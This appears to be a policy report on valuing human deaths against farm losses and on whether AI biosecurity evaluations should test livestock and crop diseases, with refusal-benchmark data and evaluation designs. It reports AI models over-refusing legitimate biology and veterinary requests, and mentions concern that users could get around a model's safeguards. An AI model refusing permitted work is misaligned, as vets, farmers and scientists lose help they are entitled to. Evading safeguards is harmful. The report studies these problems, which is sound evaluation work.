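To compare a human epidemic with a farm epidemic, an assessor has to decide what financial loss is as bad as one death. US agencies use official figures for this, and the Department of Transportation's is currently $14.2 million. At that value, a farm epidemic that costs billions can outrank an attack that kills hundreds of people, but even a small chance of a pandemic outweighs both. Assessors can avoid stating a figure by using weighted scores or separate limits, but both methods still imply one.

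Three invented events illustrate the choices. Event A is an attack on people, B is a livestock epidemic and C is a pandemic.

| Event | Deaths | Economic loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | $0.5 billion |
| B | None | $10 billion |
| C | 1,000,000 | Left out for simplicity |

### Putting a price on deaths

Analysts usually convert deaths into money using the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay to slightly reduce their own risk of dying. In an example from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), each of 100,000 people would pay $100 for a measure that prevents, on average, one death among them in a year. Together they would pay $10 million to save one statistical life. The agency stresses that this is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person.

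At $13 million per life, the 200 deaths in event A are worth $2.6 billion, and the economic loss brings the total to $3.1 billion. Event B costs $10 billion, so it counts as more than three times as bad. The two are equal only if a life is worth *V* in this equation:

200 × V + $0.5 billion = $10 billion, so V = $47.5 million

The US government has no single official value for a statistical life. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*, a 2003 circular from the White House budget office cited studies with values from $1 million to $10 million and left the choice to each agency. The Department of Transportation currently uses $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million in 2012, because it adjusts the figure for prices and real incomes. The federal health department bases its estimates on a review of studies of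 what individuals will pay to reduce their risk of death (HHS, 2026). If each death is valued at $14.2 million, the total for event A is $3.34 billion, still far below the total for event B.

The way an assessor measures economic loss can affect the result more than the value assigned to a life. In the British foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001, the Treasury's estimate of the net loss was less than a quarter of the recorded gross loss. If event B's $10 billion is a gross figure and the same ratio applies, its net loss is less than $2.5 billion, which would make event A worse.

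Disruption, such as fear and lost trust in officials, has no comparable official price.

### Weighting several scores

Multi-attribute utility analysis keeps each kind of harm on its own scale and then combines the scores. An assessor scores each harm from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst case under consideration) and gives each scale a weight, with the weights adding up to 1:

Total harm = w₁ × deaths + w₂ × money + w₃ × disruption

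Suppose the worst cases are 1,000 deaths and a loss of $20 billion, and the weights are 0.6 for deaths, 0.3 for money and 0.1 for disruption. If experts rate the disruption at 0.4 for event A and 0.5 for event B, the totals are:

- A: 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.025 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.17
- B: 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.20

This method can include disruption without converting it to dollars, but it still gives each death a dollar value. Each death adds 0.0006 to the total and each billion dollars adds 0.015, so one death counts the same as $40 million.

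That price depends on the scales as well as the weights. If the assessor extends the deaths scale to a million to include event C but keeps the weight at 0.6, one death counts the same as $40,000. An assessor who thought the 0.6 weight made deaths the priority would have cut the price of a life a thousandfold without noticing. Analysts can avoid this mistake by setting the scales first, then basing the weights on how much worse the top of each scale is than the bottom.

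CARVER + Shock, the scoring method for the food supply, is similar to this approach but simpler, because it adds scores without weighting them. Its bands treat 10,000 deaths and $100 billion in losses as equally serious, which implies a value of $10 million per death.

### Separate limits and side-by-side reports

A regulator can instead set a separate limit for each kind of harm and act when an event exceeds any of them. California's SB 53 sets limits of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in property damage. Event A exceeds the first limit, and event B exceeds the second if more than $1 billion of its $10 billion is property damage. Both fall far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, while event C far exceeds it.

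With separate limits, the regulator doesn't have to add deaths to dollars in each case, and a large loss of one kind is enough to trigger action. But separate limits can miss an attack that causes both kinds of harm. An attack that killed 45 people and destroyed $900 million of property would exceed neither of California's limits, assuming nobody was injured. If each death is valued at $13 million, that attack would be more than twice as harmful as one that killed 51 people and destroyed nothing, which would exceed the casualty limit.

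The remaining option is to report deaths, money and disruption separately and leave the trade-off to whoever makes the decision. This is often sufficient to rank events. Event C is worse than A because it kills 5,000 times as many people and would also cost far more, so we can rank them without putting a price on deaths. A and B can't be ranked this way, because A kills more people but B costs more.

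A side-by-side report may also lead decision-makers to ignore anything without a dollar figure. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* criticises the agency for no longer putting a money value on the benefits of some air pollution rules, although the rules' costs to industry still have one. In biological risk, decision-makers could neglect either deaths or monetary losses, depending on which the assessment leads with.

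### The Bioterrorism Risk Assessment

A presidential directive required the US Department of Homeland Security to assess biological threats. According to the National Academies, the department completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment on 31 January 2006 and issued the report that October. The assessment covered 28 disease agents. For each one, analysts divided an attack into a long series of steps, asked experts how likely each step was, and modelled the consequences, mainly as human deaths and illness.

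The department asked the National Research Council, then the research arm of the National Academies, to review the work. Its report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), was severely critical. The reviewers found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results, and models far more detailed than the available data could support.

They also objected that the department's assessment treated terrorists' decisions as chance events with fixed probabilities, like the failure of a valve, even though attackers can respond to defences. If a government stockpiles a vaccine against one disease, an attacker may choose another, which makes an attack with that disease more likely. The same could happen if an AI company blocked help with human pathogens but not with livestock diseases.

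The reviewers wanted human deaths and illness to remain the main consequences assessed. They recommended that the department also include other losses to society, such as the size and duration of economic and environmental damage. Duration matters because a three-month trade ban and a two-year one may look equally bad at first.

The committee concluded that the government should discard the 2006 assessment. The Department of Homeland Security disputed much of the review. Its supporting papers included a poll of risk analysis experts, a survey of the literature on modelling intelligent adversaries, and a document on "alleged" mathematical errors. Publicly, the department promised to incorporate all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later editions, which left it to decide which ones qualified.

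New editions followed in 2008 and 2010. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department's staff needed more specific guidance on how to use such assessments. Because the full assessments are classified, outsiders can't easily check how much weight economic losses now have in the results.

### GovAI's model of attacks by individuals

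Righetti's GovAI report, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), is the most detailed public attempt to estimate expected harm from AI test results. It models one scenario, in which an individual or a group of up to five people, acting without orders from a state or terrorist organisation, deliberately causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Righetti lists weapons against crops in his wider survey of threats but does not model them.

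The model expands the expected-harm formula into six inputs:

- how many people have the necessary resources
- what share of them could do the laboratory work
- what share could carry out the rest of the plan without being stopped
- what share would try in a given year
- how likely a release is to become an epidemic
- how many people such an epidemic would kill

Righetti estimates the inputs separately for biologists with laboratory PhDs, for science and engineering graduates, and for everyone else, drawing on past cases, interviews and comparisons with other kinds of violence. For the graduates, the first five central estimates multiply as follows:

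20 million × 1% × 26% × 0.03 per million × 20% ≈ 0.03% a year

With the other two groups included, he puts the chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% a year. He then supposes that trials show an AI system raising the share of graduates who could do the laboratory work from 1% to 11%, and helping people write satisfactory plans. The chance then rises to about 1% a year, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000, before any safeguards. If AI also helped to find new viruses, he estimates 52,000 deaths a year.

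Part of the rise comes from Righetti's assumption that graduates and members of the general public would be twice as likely to try if they knew that AI improved their chances. Without that assumption, multiplying his central estimates gives about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. He says his estimates of how many people would try are among the weakest parts of the evidence.

Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths at $8.75 million each, or about $100 billion a year. This figure excludes economic losses. In an appendix, he adds $0.57 million of economic damage per death, which would raise the total by less than 7%. But because he ties economic damage to the number of deaths, his method would count no damage from an epidemic that killed no one, however much trade it stopped. The method can't be extended to livestock without a separate estimate of economic loss.

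The appendix also shows how much the estimates depend on the dollar value assigned to a life. Righetti lists alternatives as low as $1.3 million, which would put the same 12,000 deaths at about $16 billion, compared with $170 billion at the Department of Transportation's value. His text puts the harm from an average epidemic at $9 trillion, but his table gives $23 trillion. The lower figure is close to the result of using $3 million per life, so it may come from an earlier draft.

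Righetti concludes that the scenario would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The deaths would meet it, but $100 billion falls short of the definition's "hundreds of billions". The comparison also mixes two quantities. OpenAI's definition describes the size of a harm, while Righetti's figure is an average over many years, most of which pass without any harm.

Six biosecurity experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) reviewed the model and made their own estimates. Righetti describes the results as broadly similar to his, but the experts expected AI to make much less difference. With AI, their median estimate rose by 2,000 deaths a year, from 5,000 to 7,000, whereas he estimated an increase of 12,000. The difference between two medians is only a rough guide to the increase the experts expected, and the reviewers had read his draft, which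 may have pulled their estimates towards his.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's survey

In a larger survey published in 2025, Bridget Williams and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to deliberately or accidentally cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people or did more than $1 trillion in damage.

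The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The superforecasters' median rose less, from 0.38% to 0.7%. The experts thought that combining safeguards on AI models with mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders would bring the risk back down to about 0.4%.

The survey gives some support to Righetti's estimates, since its participants had not seen them. For the conditions most similar to his scenario, Righetti reports that the participants' estimates rose from 0.3% to about 2%. He suggests that his starting figure of 0.15% is lower partly because he excluded laboratory accidents. But his threshold for deaths is ten times lower than the survey's, which by itself should have made his figure higher.

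The $1 trillion threshold lets the survey count economic damage as well as deaths. It implies a value of $10 million per death, close to the official US figures. But it is also about five times the highest of the estimates for a US foot-and-mouth outbreak. Even if participants counted animal epidemics, almost none would be costly enough to reach the threshold, so we can learn little from the answers about how AI might change the risk to farming.

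### How the chance of each event changes the comparison

Neither event B nor event C is certain to happen, so an assessor has to multiply each loss by its probability. Suppose B has a 10% chance and C has a 0.1% chance. At $13 million per life, the deaths in C are worth $13 trillion:

- B: 10% × $10 billion = $1 billion
- C: 0.1% × $13 trillion = $13 billion

Although B is a hundred times as likely, C has 13 times the expected loss. The gap is even larger when an AI system changes the chances, as the table shows.

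| Effect of AI on event B | Added expected loss | Equivalent change in the chance of event C |
|---|---|---|
| From 10% to 11% | $0.1 billion | From 0.1% to 0.1008% |
| From 10% to 20% | $1 billion | From 0.1% to 0.108% |
| From 10% to 100% | $9 billion | From 0.1% to 0.169% |

An AI system that doubled the chance of the livestock epidemic would add no more expected harm than one that raised the chance of the pandemic by less than 0.01 percentage points. This comparison is the strongest numerical argument for testing human pathogens first.

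However, nobody can measure such a small change. Righetti's 90% range for the present risk of an epidemic caused by an individual is 0.02% to 1.4% a year, nearly 180 times as wide as the increase that matches a doubling of B. The ranking of the two events by expected loss is more certain than the size of the gap between them, because even at 0.02%, C's expected loss would be $2.6 billion, which is more than B's.

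The calculation also can't show how much a particular model changes either chance. If something other than knowledge prevents a pandemic, such as a laboratory step that AI can't help with, a model might add nothing to C and still add $1 billion to B.

### What a money total hides

A single figure doesn't show how uncertain it is. Righetti's estimate of 2,000 expected deaths a year has a 90% range of 146 to 35,000. The 2,000 is also the median of his simulations, but the expected-harm formula uses the average, which a few enormous epidemics pull up. If his results follow a log-normal distribution, a common model for quantities with a few very large values, the average is about four times the median. An assessor who compared his median for human epidemics with an average loss for farm epidemics would understate the human risk.

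The value of a statistical life is also less suited to a catastrophe that is certain to happen than to a small risk. Suppose all the deaths in event C would be in the United States, which has 340 million people. A 0.1% chance of C would give each person about a three-in-a-million chance of dying, and the expected loss would be $13 billion, or $38 per person. People make similar trade-offs in the studies behind the official values. The $13 trillion loss from C is unlike those trade-offs because it is more than 40% of a year's income in a $30 trillion economy. The figure also omits what a million deaths could do to hospitals, families and government beyond the individual losses.

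A total in dollars does not separate permanent losses from recoverable ones. A farmer can restock a herd, and American maize growers recovered from the 1970 blight within a year, but the 200 deaths in event A are permanent. Financial losses can also last, as when a disease becomes established and farmers have to pay to control it every year. If assessments recorded how long losses last, as the National Research Council requested, a report could give the share of the damage that remains after five or ten years.

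Money totals also depend on whose losses they count and the value assigned to each loss. Some of the values that Righetti lists rise with income, so a death in a poor country counts for less than one in a rich country. Within the United States, valuing deaths differently by age has been contentious. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) withdrew Consumer Product Safety Commission guidance that assigned a higher value to children's deaths than to adults'. The commission had originally proposed using twice the adult figure for children.

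Adding up economic losses in dollars also gives little weight to losses among poor people. Righetti considers a hypothetical pandemic in which everyone in low-income and lower-middle-income countries loses 10% of their income and nobody else loses anything. World output falls by only 0.8%, but the average person loses 5.2% of their income, because just over half of the world's people live in those countries. Counting each person's percentage loss equally therefore makes the harm almost seven times as large as it is when measured in dollars. Real pandemics seem to be less unequal, and Righetti roughly estimates that adjusting for inequality would raise the economic damage by a quarter. He leaves this adjustment out of his results.

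That estimate comes from human pandemics, and farm diseases could need a larger adjustment where many poor households live off their animals and crops. Reporting the loss as a share of household income, alongside the dollar total, would show the heavier burden on these households without requiring another dollar value. Righetti similarly reports deaths separately from the dollar figures because the value assigned to a life is open to dispute.

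## Whether and how to widen the evaluations

Whether evaluations should cover animal and plant diseases depends largely on how well a model's results on human-pathogen tests already predict its abilities with those diseases. Nobody seems to have measured this, although an experiment with harmless laboratory tasks could. The extra questions would take fairly little work to write. A bigger drawback is that the resulting safeguards could block legitimate requests from farmers, vets and plant scientists, and none of the main refusal benchmarks measures how often models refuse such requests now.

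### Whether a human test can stand in for the others

A model that gives novices little help with harmless tasks modelled on work with human viruses may also give them little help with livestock viruses, because sterile technique and growing cells are much the same whichever mammal the virus infects. But if the livestock work needs less skill, a little help could be enough for a novice to succeed.

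An invented scale shows how. Skill runs from 0 to 10, the human task requires 8 and the livestock task requires 4.

| Novice's skill alone | Skill with AI | Human task | Livestock task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | Fails either way | Fails either way |
| 2 | 5 | Fails either way | Succeeds only with AI |
| 5 | 6 | Fails either way | Succeeds either way |

A test limited to the human task gives the same reassuring result in every row. For livestock, that result is correct in the top row but wrong in the middle row, where novices succeed only with the model's help. In the bottom row the model makes no difference because novices can already do the livestock task without it. Analysts of agroterrorism mostly believe that the skill barrier is low, but they have never measured it, so they can't say which row is closest to reality.

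Fungi and bacteria cause many crop diseases, so a model could do badly in virology and still know a great deal about these diseases. Tests on human pathogens can also overstate the danger to crops and livestock. A model that excels at human virology may know little about pig viruses, and a developer who assumed otherwise would block farming questions for no benefit.

A model that helps in one field may not help in another. Gupta and colleagues tested a model on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack planning. Some plans written with the model earned expert-level marks for the quality of their instructions, but the researchers confirmed a material gain over public tools only in the radiological domain, so good instructions didn't always mean uplift. The comparison is loose because those four fields differ far more than cattle virology does from human virology, and because the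 entry requirements for participants varied by field.

### An experiment with matched tasks

To test whether uplift carries over between hosts, researchers could give the same people matched tasks for each host, with and without AI. The tasks might be growing cells from a person, a cow and a plant, finding the mistake in a written procedure, and working out why a harmless experiment failed. None requires a disease agent. The tasks should involve the same kind of work for each host but keep any natural difference in difficulty, which is part of what researchers want to measure.

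*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses similar matching to study refusals. It has 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. Within each set, only the target changes, from an ordinary human protein to a protein from a dangerous organism. In the host experiment, researchers would change the host instead.

Each participant would do two versions of every task, one with AI and one without, in random order. Random order balances the effect of practice, but people who use the AI first may still remember what it taught them when they work without it. Gupta and colleagues had one group plan without the model and then revise with it, while two other groups worked under only one condition. Adding single-condition groups to the host experiment would show how much of what people learn from the AI carries over.

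The result for each host is a difference:

Uplift = share who succeed with AI − share who succeed without it

Researchers would then compare the uplift for livestock or crops with the uplift for human tasks, which takes more people than measuring uplift once. Suppose 30% of people succeed without AI. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50%, researchers need about 90 people with AI and 90 without. To detect that AI produces this rise for livestock but none for human tasks, they would need about 170 people in each of four groups, or nearly 700 in total. If everyone does both sets of tasks, and people who do well on one tend to do well on the other (a correlation of 0.5), about 170 people in total are enough. Hong and colleagues recruited nearly that many, 153, for their laboratory trial. The tasks should be easier than the central ones in that trial, which very few people completed.

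A written exam wouldn't be enough. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes gains in knowledge from "real uplift", which makes a beginner competent at a complex technical task. Real uplift includes tacit skill, which people normally acquire through years of practice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends measuring finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovering from failure separately, and reporting the results for each group of users. In evaluations of threats to farming, one useful group would be people who have worked with animals or crops but never in a laboratory. The paper also warns against comparing uplift figures from written tests with those from laboratory trials, so the researchers should use the same methods for every host.

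The table gives some possible results, with success rates before and after adding AI.

| Human tasks | Livestock tasks | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 30% to 50% | 30% to 50% | A human test can stand in for livestock |
| 30% to 32% | 40% to 65% | A model can pass the human test and still help with livestock |
| 30% to 50% | 85% to 88% | Laboratory skill is not the limit, so a livestock test would add little |
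| 30% to 50% | 30% to 32% | A human test overstates the help with livestock |

Developers need to test more than one model to learn whether the results for different hosts rise and fall together from one model to the next. Running a full laboratory trial for every model would take too long. In *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists' report on a meeting of more than 50 experts, one participant complained that research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and used models from 2022.

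A more practical plan is to run the laboratory trial with two or three models of different ability and give dozens of models matched written questions. If the written scores rank the models similarly for each host, and the laboratory results agree, developers could rely mainly on the tests for human hosts and check the other hosts occasionally. Even then, the experiment would cover only laboratory skill, not the other kinds of help someone might need to harm farming.

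### Arguments for widening

Under existing law, biological weapons include those that target animals or plants as well as people. This definition doesn't establish that every kind is worth testing for separately, but it gives developers a good reason to label their results accurately. A company that has tested only for human pathogens should say so rather than claim to have tested for biological weapons in general.

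The financial limits in AI statutes support widening the evaluations more directly, because they apply to the developers themselves. However, neither California nor New York requires a livestock test, and lost exports may not count as property damage. Still, an epidemic that led to a large enough cull would exceed California's limit even if no people died. A developer covered by the law should be able to explain why it left out such a case, even if only by saying that the scenario is unlikely.

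The third argument concerns countries that depend on farming. Agriculture makes up about 1% of the US economy but roughly a third of Ethiopia's, and it employs most Ethiopian workers. A model released in California may be available in both countries, and a loss that Americans would barely notice could be a national crisis in Ethiopia. That is a good reason to test for the danger. However, countries with few vets and plant pathologists also have the most to gain from an AI system that answers questions about sick animals and failing crops, which is a reason to keep the resulting safeguards narrow.

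### Arguments against widening

The main objection is that pandemics dominate expected harm. In the earlier comparison, the pandemic had 13 times the expected loss of the livestock epidemic, which supports testing human pathogens first. It says less about what to test next, because the value of a test also depends on whether anyone will act on the result:

Value of a test = chance that it changes a decision × harm that the change prevents

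If a model raised both risks by the same proportion, and safeguards worked equally well against each, preventing the added human harm would be worth 13 times as much as preventing the added agricultural harm. An agricultural test would then be worth more than another test on human pathogens if it were over 13 times as likely to change a decision. That is possible when a model already has a High rating and results from several human-pathogen tests, because one more high score would change very little. It is much less plausible for a company that hasn't yet properly tested its models on human pathogens.

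Another objection is that AI adds little if attacks on farming are rare because people lack the motive rather than the skill. The results without AI in the matched experiment would help to test this for known diseases. The objection is weaker for modified diseases, which would demand far more skill.

Testing time and experts are scarce, but some tests need much less of them than others. The questions in the WMDP benchmark cost about $50 each. At that rate, 200 multiple-choice questions on farm diseases would cost about $10,000, although difficult troubleshooting questions would cost more. Hong and colleagues' trial offered its participants nearly 24,000 hours of laboratory time in total. Any large developer could afford an agricultural question set, but not a laboratory trial for every model. Veterinary and plant scientists could write the questions without taking much time from specialists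 in human disease, though the staff who run the tests and protect the data would have more work.

Detailed tests could also inform attackers, but evaluators already have ways to limit this risk. Wintermute and colleagues published two of their 107 tasks and restricted access to the rest. Weidener and colleagues withheld the text of 15 prompts that any well-designed model should refuse, but published a digital fingerprint of each so other researchers can check they have the right version.

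Evaluation results can be as sensitive as the questions. Most of the models in SecureBio's refusal benchmark, *BioTIER*, answered all 12 prompts in one theme, which the paper identifies only by a code. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strictest model overall, usually answered half of them. An overall score can hide a serious gap like this, which is a reason to score farm diseases separately. Publishing the separate score could reveal such a gap, which is a reason to send that score to the developer and a government evaluator and publish only whether the model met the limit.

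### What wider safeguards could cost legitimate users

A developer that finds a model too helpful with animal disease will probably train it to refuse more requests or add a filter. Ordinary questions can then trigger the safeguards. The evidence on how often this happens comes from general biology, and the rates vary greatly.

| Test | Legitimate requests | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| *BioTIER* | 144 questions on general biology and on safe aspects of sensitive topics | Under 2% for most of 52 models; 23.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
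| Weidener and colleagues | 47 design tasks involving ordinary human proteins | 20.0% across 19 models; from 0% to 91.5% for individual models |
| Wintermute and colleagues | 61 tasks based on published research | 7% to 74% across 16 set-ups |

The type of request may explain much of the variation. *BioTIER*'s harmless questions are generally short and conceptual, while the other two tests use requests for professional work. A farmer's question about why a calf is limping is probably closer to those in *BioTIER*, and a scientist's request for help designing a pig vaccine is probably closer to those in the other two. Newer models aren't necessarily stricter with simple questions. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the language model Beam answered 97.2% of the harmless *BioTIER* prompts, and the other models in the report answered between 97.7% and 100%.

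None of these rates measures how models handle farm questions. *BioTIER* divides its harmless prompts into 24 themes, including parasitology and general microbiology, but none is specific to livestock health, veterinary medicine or crop disease. Wintermute and colleagues give no separate rate for plant biology, and Weidener and colleagues' harmless targets are all human proteins. Both groups work for companies and focus mainly on AI for professional research, so their tasks are a poor guide to everyday use.

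Vets and plant pathologists may still be especially likely to be refused because they routinely discuss infection and pathogens. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly refused five of the six harmless *BioTIER* prompts about how pathogens evolve, which is also the subject of a vet's question about whether a cattle virus has changed since the last outbreak. Wintermute and colleagues found that set-ups that refused more legitimate tasks also refused more of the concealed hazards (correlation 0.91), which fits their view that filters react mainly to wording.

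Stricter refusal doesn't always make a model safer. Weidener and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of harmless design tasks and Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%, although both refused every task in the most dangerous group. But better protection need not make a model less useful to ordinary users. When SecureBio retested Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model had become much stricter with hazardous prompts, but its handling of harmless ones had barely changed.

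Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a broad filter that sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). An update in August cut these diversions by about 85%. Anthropic expected the change to help healthcare professionals and students, and did not mention vets. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. This is milder than a refusal, but a veterinary virologist would rarely get an answer from the stronger model.

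Developers can reduce the burden on legitimate users by giving verified professionals more access. Anthropic has a verification programme for life scientists, and its *Expanding support for scientists* describes work with the US government on access to its most capable models. One of its research plans requires the applicant to lead research at an academic or non-profit institution. If access to agricultural knowledge had the same condition, most vets, farm advisers and commercial plant breeders would not qualify.

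When attackers are rare, a filter with even a small error rate can block far more legitimate questions than malicious ones. Suppose users ask a million questions a month about animal and plant disease, and 20 of them are malicious. A filter that catches 95% of the malicious questions and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest would block 19 malicious questions and about 20,000 legitimate ones. If it wrongly blocks 20% of the rest, it would block about 200,000 legitimate questions. A developer might accept blocking that many to prevent a pandemic but not to prevent a smaller financial loss.

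Refusals could make a natural outbreak worse, because late detection of a disease such as foot-and-mouth is so costly. A farmer who gets no answer about blisters on a cow's feet may wait another day before calling a vet, or may call sooner than if a chatbot had offered reassurance. Developers could make early detection more likely by having the model tell the user how to contact the official veterinary service, whether or not it answers the question.

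A strict filter at one company also does little to prevent misuse of models elsewhere. Attackers can use the most permissive capable model, while legitimate users of the strict one still get refusals. This weakens the case for any broad filter, especially one meant to prevent smaller harms.

Before extending a filter to farm diseases, a developer should measure how often it blocks ordinary farming questions. A benchmark like *BioTIER* would need only 18 more prompts to cover livestock health, veterinary research and crop disease, with six prompts for each theme. Asking matched questions about a person, a cow and a wheat plant would also show whether the filter treats the hosts differently.

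### Five designs compared

An invented model makes the choices easier to compare. The table shows how many novices complete harmless proxy tasks for four kinds of disease.

| Tasks modelled on | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pathogens | 25% | 40% | 15 points |
| Zoonotic pathogens | 25% | 43% | 18 points |
| Livestock diseases that do not infect people | 40% | 72% | 32 points |
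| Crop diseases | 30% | 38% | 8 points |

Suppose the developer acts when uplift on tasks about attacks on people exceeds 20 points, and that an agricultural module has a higher limit of 30 points because an attack on farming would usually do less harm. The developer would then make different decisions about the same model depending on the design of the evaluation.

| Design | What it can detect | Extra cost | What this model triggers |
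|---|---|---|---|
| People only | Help with human disease | None | Nothing: 15 points is below 20 |
| People plus zoonotic pathogens | Also help with diseases that people and animals share | A few more questions and some veterinary advice | Nothing: 18 points is below 20 |
| Separate agricultural module | Also help specific to livestock and crops | New questions, experts and a set of harmless prompts | Agricultural safeguards: 32 points is above 30 |
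| One limit for all hosts | The same as the separate module | The same tests, but more refusals | Full biological safeguards: 32 points is above 20 |
| Human tests plus a loss estimate | Large financial losses, if human results carry over | A few weeks of an economist's time | A review, if the estimate exceeds its limit |

Testing only human pathogens is reasonable if the matched experiment shows that uplift carries over. Until then, the developer of this model would not know that it greatly helps novices with the livestock tasks.

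Adding zoonotic pathogens is the easiest extension, since many of them already appear in evaluations of threats to people. This would cover some diseases that could harm both people and farming, but would leave out foot-and-mouth disease, African swine fever and almost every crop disease. The evaluations also wouldn't count financial loss unless the developer changed the consequence measure too.

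With a separate agricultural module, the developer can respond in proportion. It might restrict detailed help with the most damaging animal diseases, offer verified vets more access and release the model on schedule. It could also respond to the result with more testing before adding any new safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum recommends using the industry's existing human threshold mainly to decide whether a model needs further assessment or protection. The weakness is that nobody has good evidence that 30 points is the right limit, and setting it too low would produce needless refusals.

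A single limit for all hosts is simpler to explain and harder to evade, but under it a 20-point gain on a crop task counts as much as the same gain on a pandemic-related task. It would trigger the strictest safeguards for this model because of the livestock result, even though the human result was acceptable. A limit on expected harm could allow for the difference between hosts, but nobody can yet check the estimates it would require.

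Adding a loss estimate to tests involving human pathogens requires no new work with participants. An analyst could assume that AI raises success against livestock by the same ratio as on the human-pathogen tasks, where it rose from 25% to 40%, a ratio of 1.6. If a $10 billion livestock epidemic had a 10% chance of happening each year, its chance would rise to 16% and the expected annual loss would rise by $600 million. That would exceed a limit of, say, $500 million. If the starting chance were 1%, the increase would be only $60 million, below the limit. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the starting chance, which is a guess about attackers. It also assumes that AI's effect on the human-pathogen tasks carries over to livestock, which nobody has tested.

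A loss estimate is still worth making for attacks on people, which could also close businesses and borders, but it doesn't replace an agricultural module. For a developer that already tests human pathogens well, a small agricultural module looks like the best way to start, with written questions first and laboratory work only if the scores are worrying. If the matched experiment later showed that results for human pathogens carry over to agriculture, the developer could drop the module or run it less often.

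### Who could supply expertise and set the limits

The US Department of Agriculture could supply most of what American evaluators lack. It maintains the lists of dangerous animal and plant agents, employs veterinarians and plant pathologists, and estimates losses from outbreaks. In Britain, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and the Pirbright Institute, which studies livestock viruses, have similar expertise.

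The World Organisation for Animal Health, which keeps the official lists of disease-free countries, could help choose which diseases to include. For plants, evaluators could turn to the International Plant Protection Convention, a treaty whose secretariat is at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The convention sets plant health standards but doesn't officially recognize countries as disease-free.

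AI institutes are better placed to run the tests. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have both tested companies' models for biological risk before release. Both have secure facilities and experience with language models, but they would need help writing and marking questions about farm diseases.

There is little public evidence that agricultural bodies take part in these evaluations. SecureBio developed the list of risks in *BioTIER* with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, RAND, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund and experts at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. When the US institute set up a federal taskforce on testing AI for national security risks in 2024, its first members came from defence, energy, homeland security and health. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls for AI that monitors human,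 animal and plant disease, but its list of groups that would benefit includes public health and law enforcement and omits agriculture and veterinary medicine. This evidence is incomplete, since agriculture officials may advise companies or AI institutes privately.

Nobody has clear authority to set an agricultural limit either. According to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, no federal framework requires developers to evaluate biological risk before releasing a model. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* proposes that the government require independent biological tests for any model it buys or uses, and protect developers from some liability if they submit to testing and address the risks. It leaves open who should declare that a model has crossed a threshold.

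A dispute over Claude Fable shows the danger of waiting until a model is ready to decide how much livestock loss is too much. SecureBio says the US Commerce Department was worried that users could get around the model's safeguards and reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide, and the department later lifted the restrictions. A sudden withdrawal over a livestock result would be hard to justify if nobody had agreed on a limit beforehand.

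One way to divide the work is to follow the select agent programme, in which the health and agriculture departments keep separate lists. For AI, the agriculture department could propose the loss limit and the diseases to test, an AI institute could run the tests, and the developer could choose safeguards that meet the limit. The agriculture department also promotes American farm exports, so it might exaggerate possible losses or prefer not to discuss weaknesses that could alarm trading partners. Economists from another department should therefore check its estimates.

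Involving another department could make coordination harder. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists meeting already complained that responsibility was split between agencies, levels of government and companies. The meeting's report suggests creating a team to quickly measure AI uplift in biology. Including a few veterinary and plant scientists from the start would be simpler than creating a separate team for agriculture.

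A national limit would still suit some countries better than others. A loss of $1 billion is minor for the United States but could be disastrous for a small country that depends on livestock. The two international bodies could express the limit as a share of a country's farm income and ask members which diseases worry them most. Neither can compel an AI company to run a test, so they would need the support of governments that can.
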